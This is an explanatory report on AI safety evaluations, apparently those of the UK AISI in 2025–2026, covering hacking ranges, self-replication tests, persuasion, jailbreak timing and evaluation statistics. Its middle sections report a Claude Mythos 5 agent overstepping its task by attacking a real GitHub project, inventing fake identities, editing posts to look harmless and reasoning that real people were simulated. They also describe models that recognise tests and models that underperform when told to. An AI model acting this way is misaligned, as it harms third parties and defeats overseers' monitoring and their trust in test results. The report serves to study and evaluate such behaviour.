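AISI judged that models were unlikely to complete all the steps needed to copy themselves across the internet in the real world, so the self-replication row is less alarming than it may look. The row comes from 11 tests in a set called RepliBench, which covers the skills a model would need, such as passing the identity checks for a financial account or buying time on a cloud computer. Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and computing power. They did much worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

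In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level hacking task. Models still largely failed on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Of the first three flags on a nine-flag range, models increasingly captured the easiest but rarely the other two. AISI also found that the time an expert needed to break a model's safeguards varied widely between models.

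AISI pools these results and leaves out the names of models and companies, so outsiders cannot rerun a test on the same model and compare. The broad direction is still convincing, because it appears in several unrelated fields and the changes are too large to be due to chance. AISI promised regular editions, but its list of posts in late November 2026 showed no second one. It has published its newer findings as separate posts, which do name the models.

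### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published later that month, covers capture-the-flag tasks and two cyber ranges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives approximate success rates for the other levels: 95% on the easiest tasks, 85% at apprentice level, and 93% at practitioner level, just below expert.

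The model did better on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice tasks, probably because AISI set a higher token limit for the harder tasks. Testers limit how many *tokens* (short pieces of text) a model may process in each attempt, and AISI allowed 50 million on the two harder levels but only 2.5 million on the two easier ones.

The first range, *The Last Ones*, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the second range, *Cooling Tower*, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview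 failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so the failure shows almost nothing about its skill with that equipment.

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model attempted 95 tasks across the four levels and solved 71.4% of the expert ones, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73% earlier that month, and that 4.4-point difference is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the models.

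The range results are even less precise. With ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 2 successes with a rate from about 3% to 56%. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. That first success is more informative than the increase from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones, which could easily be luck.

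A 30% success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. In AISI's ranges, failed attempts carried no penalty, since nobody was monitoring the network and alarms had no consequences. On a real network, the first failure might prompt security staff to intervene. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

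The most important finding of the spring is probably that two companies reached this level within weeks of each other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If AISI is right, a company cannot avoid building a model that is good at hacking simply by not trying to build one.

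### How to fit a doubling time

Scores on a fixed set of tasks are a poor way to follow progress over several years, because they stop rising once models can do every task in the set. Task length gives a more open-ended scale. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI uses a method developed by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

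1. Give every task a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
2. Run a model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer. A common choice is P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve drops.
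4. Read off the horizon. For 80% reliability, solve P(t) = 0.8, which gives t = h × 0.25^(1/k). If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.
5. Repeat for the best model of each period, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the date: log₂ H = a + m/D, where m counts months. D is the *doubling time*.

If the horizon rose from 10 minutes to 40 minutes in 16 months, it would have doubled twice, and D, the doubling time in months, would be 8. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) over a year, so small differences in D have a large effect on annual growth. One starting point is AISI's estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

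| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 16-minute horizon after one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 45 minutes | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 94 minutes | 34-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 128 minutes | 64-fold |

AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025, and at 4.7 months by February 2026. The newer estimate counts from late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared, while the Trends Report's chart goes back to early 2023, so the later starting point may explain part of the change. The newer estimate does not depend on any one model, since leaving one out still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months over about the same period, which gives AISI's estimate some support because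 METR uses different tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above the trend, but AISI could not tell by how much. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit. When a model never fails, AISI cannot tell from the data where the curve starts to fall, so step 4 no longer gives a usable answer.

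AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges, because without the cap it cannot calculate a time horizon for the newest models. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model. The cap also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from a larger token budget. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising its caps changed the apparent rate of progress.

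A doubling time therefore depends on the set of tasks and the budget as well as on the AI. AISI says that the fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The figures do support the claim that the length of hacking task a model can handle alone was doubling in months rather than years.

### A harder range

By the spring, AISI's tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress by the strongest models, and other researchers saw the same problem. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concluded that capture-the-flag tasks might be close to the limit of what they could measure and that future tests should include active defenders. AISI built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. It designed the hardest, *Zero Energy*, without planting any route for an attacker to find, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's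 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Two models solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation the first time AISI used it, according to results published on 1 December. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs is much stronger evidence than three in ten, since it makes a true success rate below about 74% unlikely.

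The Zero Energy cyber range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and its machines have automatic protection. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the credentials of the research system's administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

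The test was easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. No people were defending the network, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. But AISI believes that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes it calling them "a floor, not a ceiling".

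The security company Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved every individual task in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's most useful figure here is for evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it finished and Sol never solved it. The new models had become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, which a range with nobody monitoring it does not test.

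The NCSC's Peter Haigh distinguished capability from risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could escape a competent security team. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Willing attackers also exist, as AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

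### Persuasion, a case of measurement replacing conjecture

Many people have feared that AI will soon be able to persuade voters of almost anything. They usually expect larger models to be far more persuasive and to use personal data to tailor their arguments to each person. Both claims are plausible, but for years there was little evidence about either.

AISI and four universities tested both ideas in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten exchanges, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for one of 707 positions and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as storytelling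 or giving facts. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

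Model size affected persuasiveness less than is often claimed. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's further training were 3.5 points apart. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* notes that this gap is larger than the researchers' statistical model predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

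Personal data made even less difference. The researchers tried three ways of giving models information about the person, including their age, politics and reasons for their views. The average gain was 0.43 points, and all three gained less than one point.

Models were more persuasive when they used facts, or at least claims that looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on information shifted opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than with the basic instruction. Telling them to appeal to the listener's own moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Training aimed at persuasion also helped. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would shift opinion most, and had the chatbot send that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the earlier of the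 two GPT-4o versions.

Governments can't concentrate only on the few companies with the largest models, because a group with a model that runs on a laptop can make it similarly persuasive through training. The study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. AISI warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce dozens of facts may just run out of accurate ones.

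The link between the number of claims and persuasion was at first only a correlation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They set models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching and limited the AI, which normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, to messages of about 51 words at human writing speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit reduced length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could produce.

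The follow-up also measured real donations to Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them.

These results show only what models can do when their operators tell them to persuade. AISI found that when people used AI to look up political issues for themselves, their knowledge improved almost exactly as much as with an ordinary internet search. Deliberate persuasion outside an experiment would also work only if people stayed in the conversation. AISI says it is unclear whether they would, although the paid volunteers in the *Science* study stayed for an average of seven exchanges when they could have left after two.

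## Measuring safeguards and model behaviour

The safety of a new AI model depends on whether it could do serious harm if someone made it try, whether someone could get past its safeguards, and whether it would do harm that nobody asked for. Capability evaluations address only the first question.

Tests of a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour can give very different results for the same model. AISI usually switches off a developer's filters when it measures hacking skill, so a strong result on a cyber range does not show what a criminal could do with the released version. A model can also have a skill that it never uses unprompted. In 2025 AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform on a test when told to, but it had not found any doing so without being told.

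### Timing an expert attacker

To test safeguards, AISI's staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policy forbids. A successful attack is a *jailbreak*, and a *universal* jailbreak works on a range of harmful requests. AISI records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that produces answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

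In the Trends Report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system required a new attack that took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI still bypassed the safeguards, as it had with every system it had tested.

The comparison does not establish a trend across generations of models. AISI did not name the two systems, so they may come from different companies, and both figures concern biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems.

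Time to first success is also a noisy measure. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. If two systems were equally hard to break, one search on the later system would take at least r times as long as one search on the earlier system with probability 1/(1 + r). For r = 42 (seven hours against ten minutes), that is about 2%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But if each figure comes from a single search, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1 to over 1,600. The later system was probably harder to break, but "40 times" is a very rough estimate of the difference.

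Expert time also leaves out several things that matter for risk:

- *Whether the answers are any use.* A model that complies may still be wrong, or may write something that a novice cannot follow. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk for this reason.
- *What the second attacker pays.* Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person needs only to find it, which is why the first system fell in ten minutes. A company can patch a model that it hosts, but nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
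- *What happens afterwards.* Some companies look for malicious users and ban them. An attacker who gets one answer and then loses the account may not get far.
- *Attackers that are not people.* In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour are a poor unit of cost when software does the searching.

Using data from a public competition, AISI found that models' capability, as measured by a standard science test, accounted for under 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attackers (R² = 0.097). Robustness seems to depend instead on how much work a company puts into its defences and which products and subjects it chooses to defend. Expert time is useful here because it shows which companies have done that work.

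AISI argues that safeguards are useful even if experts can break them, because they give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so someone will eventually have that ability without the safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay that moment, though the delay is short for open-weight models. One possible defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

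### Testing what a model will do

AISI (2026) defines *alignment* as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits set for it. Behaviour evaluations test for this. In November 2025, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described these evaluations as still at an early stage.

Evaluations of how a model tends to behave are harder to do well than capability evaluations. A single success is enough to prove that a model can take over a network. To learn how often it would attack a third party unasked, testers need many situations in which an attack is possible, nobody has requested one, and the model has no reason to treat the choice as an exercise. In July 2026, AISI came across one such situation by accident during a capability evaluation.

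### The July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models 122 times in total, with the companies' cyber filters off and the internet on, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour.

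They found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The worst case was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

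The test had pushed the model towards deception, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. These faults cannot fully explain the conduct, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

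Mythos 5 attacked strangers in 9 of 43 hard tasks (21%), but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it does so, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The incident also provides no evidence about safeguards, because AISI had turned off the filters that might have blocked the attack.

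### Replaying the attack

AISI's first account left open whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. The model had referred to its targets as "personas". If it had made that mistake, better information should have stopped it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made its wording neutral.

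1. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
2. They let the model continue, with another model inventing the response to each action, so that nothing reached the internet.
3. Separately, they stopped and asked the model whether going on would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.
4. They repeated this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model.

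With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it still continued the attack in every run. Preparing for an attack counted as continuing it.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from all 25. Those three attacks are alarming, but the drop is the larger result. The prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas a list of facts about the victim had no visible effect. With so few runs, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

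Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would say that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all made by Anthropic.

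Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any reasoning about real-world harm. When asked whether the maintainer was real, models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, although many human programmers have such a file. In some answers, Mythos 5 also cited the date, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were artificial.

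The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

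### Anthropic's conclusions and AISI's repairs

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic did its own replays, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So two teams using different methods both found that the behaviour was easy to reproduce and unusually strong in this model.

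The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic as also concluding that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. The company said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But after a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are weakest when the model has convinced itself that its actions are justified.

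Anthropic and AISI shared their findings as they worked and published on the same day. Each also had a stake in the findings, because Anthropic had built the model and AISI had designed the test that allowed it to act freely. AISI has given the transcripts to the non-profit METR for an outside review.

In August AISI announced changes to its testing. Staff would have to justify internet access each time, and finer controls would limit what an agent can reach. AISI would introduce monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test; in July only general security monitoring had caught the problem, three days after it began. It would also check that each task is correctly specified and has a permitted solution. It began reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

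Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests by October. AISI said that month that its security changes were still incomplete. It had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so a test range without open internet access may understate what a model can do and may also look more like a test to the model.

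### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

An incident on one range cannot show how widespread a behaviour is, so AISI built an evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model receives a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary saying that earlier attempts have failed. The testers record whether the model tries to attack an outside party instead. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Järviniemi and colleagues later published results for eight models.

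| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
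| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column is as important as the percentages, because behaviour evaluations are supposed to separate inclination from ability and a rate of misconduct alone does not. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it identified no workable way to do so. A more skilled model with the same inclinations might well have attacked.

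GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Even if Astra had attacked in all of the other 11%, those runs would account for only about a third of its attacks. At least two thirds of the attacks therefore came from runs whose reasoning included this statement.

AISI responds that the attacks broke the rules of the task even in a simulation, and that evaluators should still count such behaviour as important evidence, since in July Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated. The first point is sound, but it concerns obedience to instructions more than willingness to hurt people. The second is strong for Mythos 5 but weaker for Astra, whose statements in these tests were true. The 32% is good evidence that Astra will exceed its instructions when it thinks nothing is real, but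 a poor estimate of how often it would attack a real project.

The newer Claude models scored low, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested for alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

### The standard set by *Lessons from a Chimp*

A year before the incident, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, had argued that research on misbehaving AI needed stricter methods. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and collected striking anecdotes. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but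 she might equally have been naming the water and then the bird, and it was impossible to tell which from one anecdote.

Summerfield and colleagues wanted AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes. They argued that experiments should have a control condition, so that readers can see whether the behaviour disappears when its supposed cause is removed, and that researchers should state their hypotheses before they look at the results. They also argued against inferring motives from anecdotes, even when the transcript is vivid.

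AISI's August report was the closest to an anecdote, since most of its force came from one long run by one model. It called the conduct deception but conceded that AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The October work is far better because it used hundreds of repeated runs, put several models through the same situation, and varied the information about the victim while holding the rest fairly constant. The result is evidence that the behaviour was not just an honest mistake.

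All 100 scenarios also began with a record of failure. Without control scenarios that lacked one, the simulations cannot show how much repeated failure contributes to the attacks, although AISI had named near-impossible tasks as a likely cause. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models under test, also ran the simulated world and classified the results, so its work in both roles should be checked separately.

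The study only partly meets the standard of stating hypotheses in advance. The researchers formed an idea from the July incident and tested it on 100 new situations, which gives much of the protection that an advance prediction would. But they drew up their list of invalid arguments after reading the models' answers. Because the maintainer was real, arguments that he or she was simulated led to a false conclusion and would have stood out as bad, while poor arguments that the maintainer was real would have been easier to overlook.

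The work comes closest to breaking the rule about motives when it uses the term "motivated reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues use the term carefully and say that the motivation is difficult to analyse. They have shown that Mythos 5's errors favoured continuing its task. A further experiment could test the motive directly by giving the model the same evidence about the same person in a task where attacking that person would gain nothing. If Mythos 5 still classified the person as simulated, the mistake would be explained by a poor ability to tell real people from simulated ones rather than by a desire to finish the task.

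## From a test result to a claim about risk

A model's failure to complete a dangerous task in testing shows that the model is safe to release only if several further assumptions hold. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that some of these assumptions fail easily.

### Validity and reliability

A test is *valid* if it measures what its makers say it measures, and *reliable* if repeating it would give much the same result.

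AISI's private biology questions are a fairly reliable test because there are many of them and AISI asks each one repeatedly. They are also a valid measure of a model's theoretical knowledge of biology, but not of how much the model would help a novice grow a virus, unless someone shows that the two are correlated.

A test on a cyber range resembles a real attack much more closely than a set of questions does, but each attempt is expensive, so testers make few of them, and repeating the test could easily give a different success rate.

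### Eight premises

In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which try to show that a system is safe in some respect because it lacks a dangerous skill such as hacking. To get from a failed test to a safe release, such an argument needs roughly these premises:

1. *The failure was genuine.* The tools worked, the model did not simply refuse, and the grader marked the attempt correctly.
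2. *The model would fail again.* The testers made enough attempts to rule out an occasional success.
3. *The tasks represent the danger.* A model that fails them would also fail at whatever a real attacker might ask for.
4. *The testers brought out the model's full ability.* Better prompts, better tools or a bigger budget would not have changed the result.
5. *The model did not act differently because it recognised the test.*
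6. *People could not succeed with the model's help either.*
7. *Nothing important will change after release.* Nobody will build much better tools for the model, and running it will not become much cheaper.
8. *The model poses no other serious danger.* A model that is bad at hacking might still be good at chemistry.

If each of the eight premises had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all eight were true would be only 66%. Real premises are not independent, but the calculation shows why a long argument can be weak even when every step looks sound.

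A test result can misrepresent what a model is able to do. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that staff found model refusals and faulty tools when they reviewed 6,390 records of test runs. A tester who records a refusal as a failure makes the model look less able than it is.

### How much ten failures prove

Suppose a model has a true success rate p and each attempt is independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten failures in a row, the bound is about 26%.

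| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the true success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

A success rate of 1% can still pose a risk, because an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts can also be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, the average run on a hacking task cost about $10 even with a generous budget, so 100 attempts would cost around $1,000.

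The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. A model may get stuck at the same step of the same task every time. Ten failures then show that it cannot do that task, but they give almost no evidence about whether it can do the next one.

### What a statistical model adds

NIST AI 800-3, a technical report from February 2026, addresses this problem. NIST's *New Report* explains that evaluators usually publish one accuracy figure without making clear which of two things it estimates. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while *generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Claims about risk normally need generalised accuracy, because attackers are not limited to the cases in a test set.

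The difference matters most for the margin of error. Suppose a test has n questions and the model attempts each one m times. Let B be the variance in its success rate between questions, and W the average variance between its answers to the same question. The standard errors are:

- for benchmark accuracy, √(W/nm)
- for generalised accuracy, √(B/n + W/nm)

With 50 questions, ten attempts at each, and invented values of B = 0.15 and W = 0.10 that fit an average score of 50%, the 95% margin is about ±3 points for benchmark accuracy and ±11 points for generalised accuracy. Narrowing the second margin much would require new questions, because even a thousand attempts at each of the same 50 would barely reduce it.

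NIST recommends that evaluators write down a statistical model of how the results arise. It demonstrates a *generalised linear mixed model*, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. A simple version is ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, where p is the chance of a correct answer. NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks and generally got narrower margins of error for generalised accuracy than with conventional methods.

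The method also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading tables and one about spotting logical fallacies. The models tended to get the same table problems right or wrong each time, but were less consistent on any given fallacy question. An average score does not show this difference, which matters for misuse because repeated attempts help an attacker much more when the model is inconsistent.

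NIST also found that the difficulty labels in one science benchmark had little relation to which questions were hard for the models. Grading hacking tasks by the experience a human would need may have the same problem.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar approach at AISI. HiBayES is a software package for *hierarchical* models, which group questions into topics and topics into broader fields. Results in one topic then inform the estimate for a related topic, which helps when each topic has fewer than 20 data points. The software gives a range of plausible values for each quantity rather than a single number.

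In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates overall performance at about midway between the two scores, with a wide uncertainty range. Giving the two fields equal weight is also a choice, but the analyst has to state it.

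Luettgau and colleagues also discuss safety thresholds. If a company says it will worry once a model gets 25% of a test right, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. The company should ask how probable it is that the model's true success rate exceeds 25%. By the formula above, even if the model failed ten times in a row, that would not quite rule out a rate above 25%.

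A *null result*, one that shows no clear difference, can mean that two things are about equal or that the test was too small to tell them apart. Luettgau and colleagues try to separate these cases by comparing the plausible ranges for two models. They call the models different if the ranges do not overlap and equivalent if one range lies entirely inside the other. They treat a partial overlap as inconclusive. The rule for equivalence is too generous, because two models that each succeeded once in two attempts would have identical ranges and count as equivalent despite having barely been tested. A safer method is to decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore, and then check that the data rule out anything larger.

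No statistical model can make up for having almost no data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that gives no statistics when there are fewer than 15 samples.

### Larger budgets

AISI's work in 2026 shows how much one elicitation choice, the token limit, can affect a result. In the March study, AISI and Irregular gave models much higher limits than usual on their private hacking tasks. Models solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

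AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Under a 25% threshold, the model would look safe at the first budget and dangerous at the second.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of tasks, with ten runs at each task. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the software had saved it.

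| Test | Usual token budget | Raised to | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

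Larger budgets do not help on every test. The usual budget was already large on the two software tests, and models stopped improving early on the medical test. The mathematics result is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth more than eight points.

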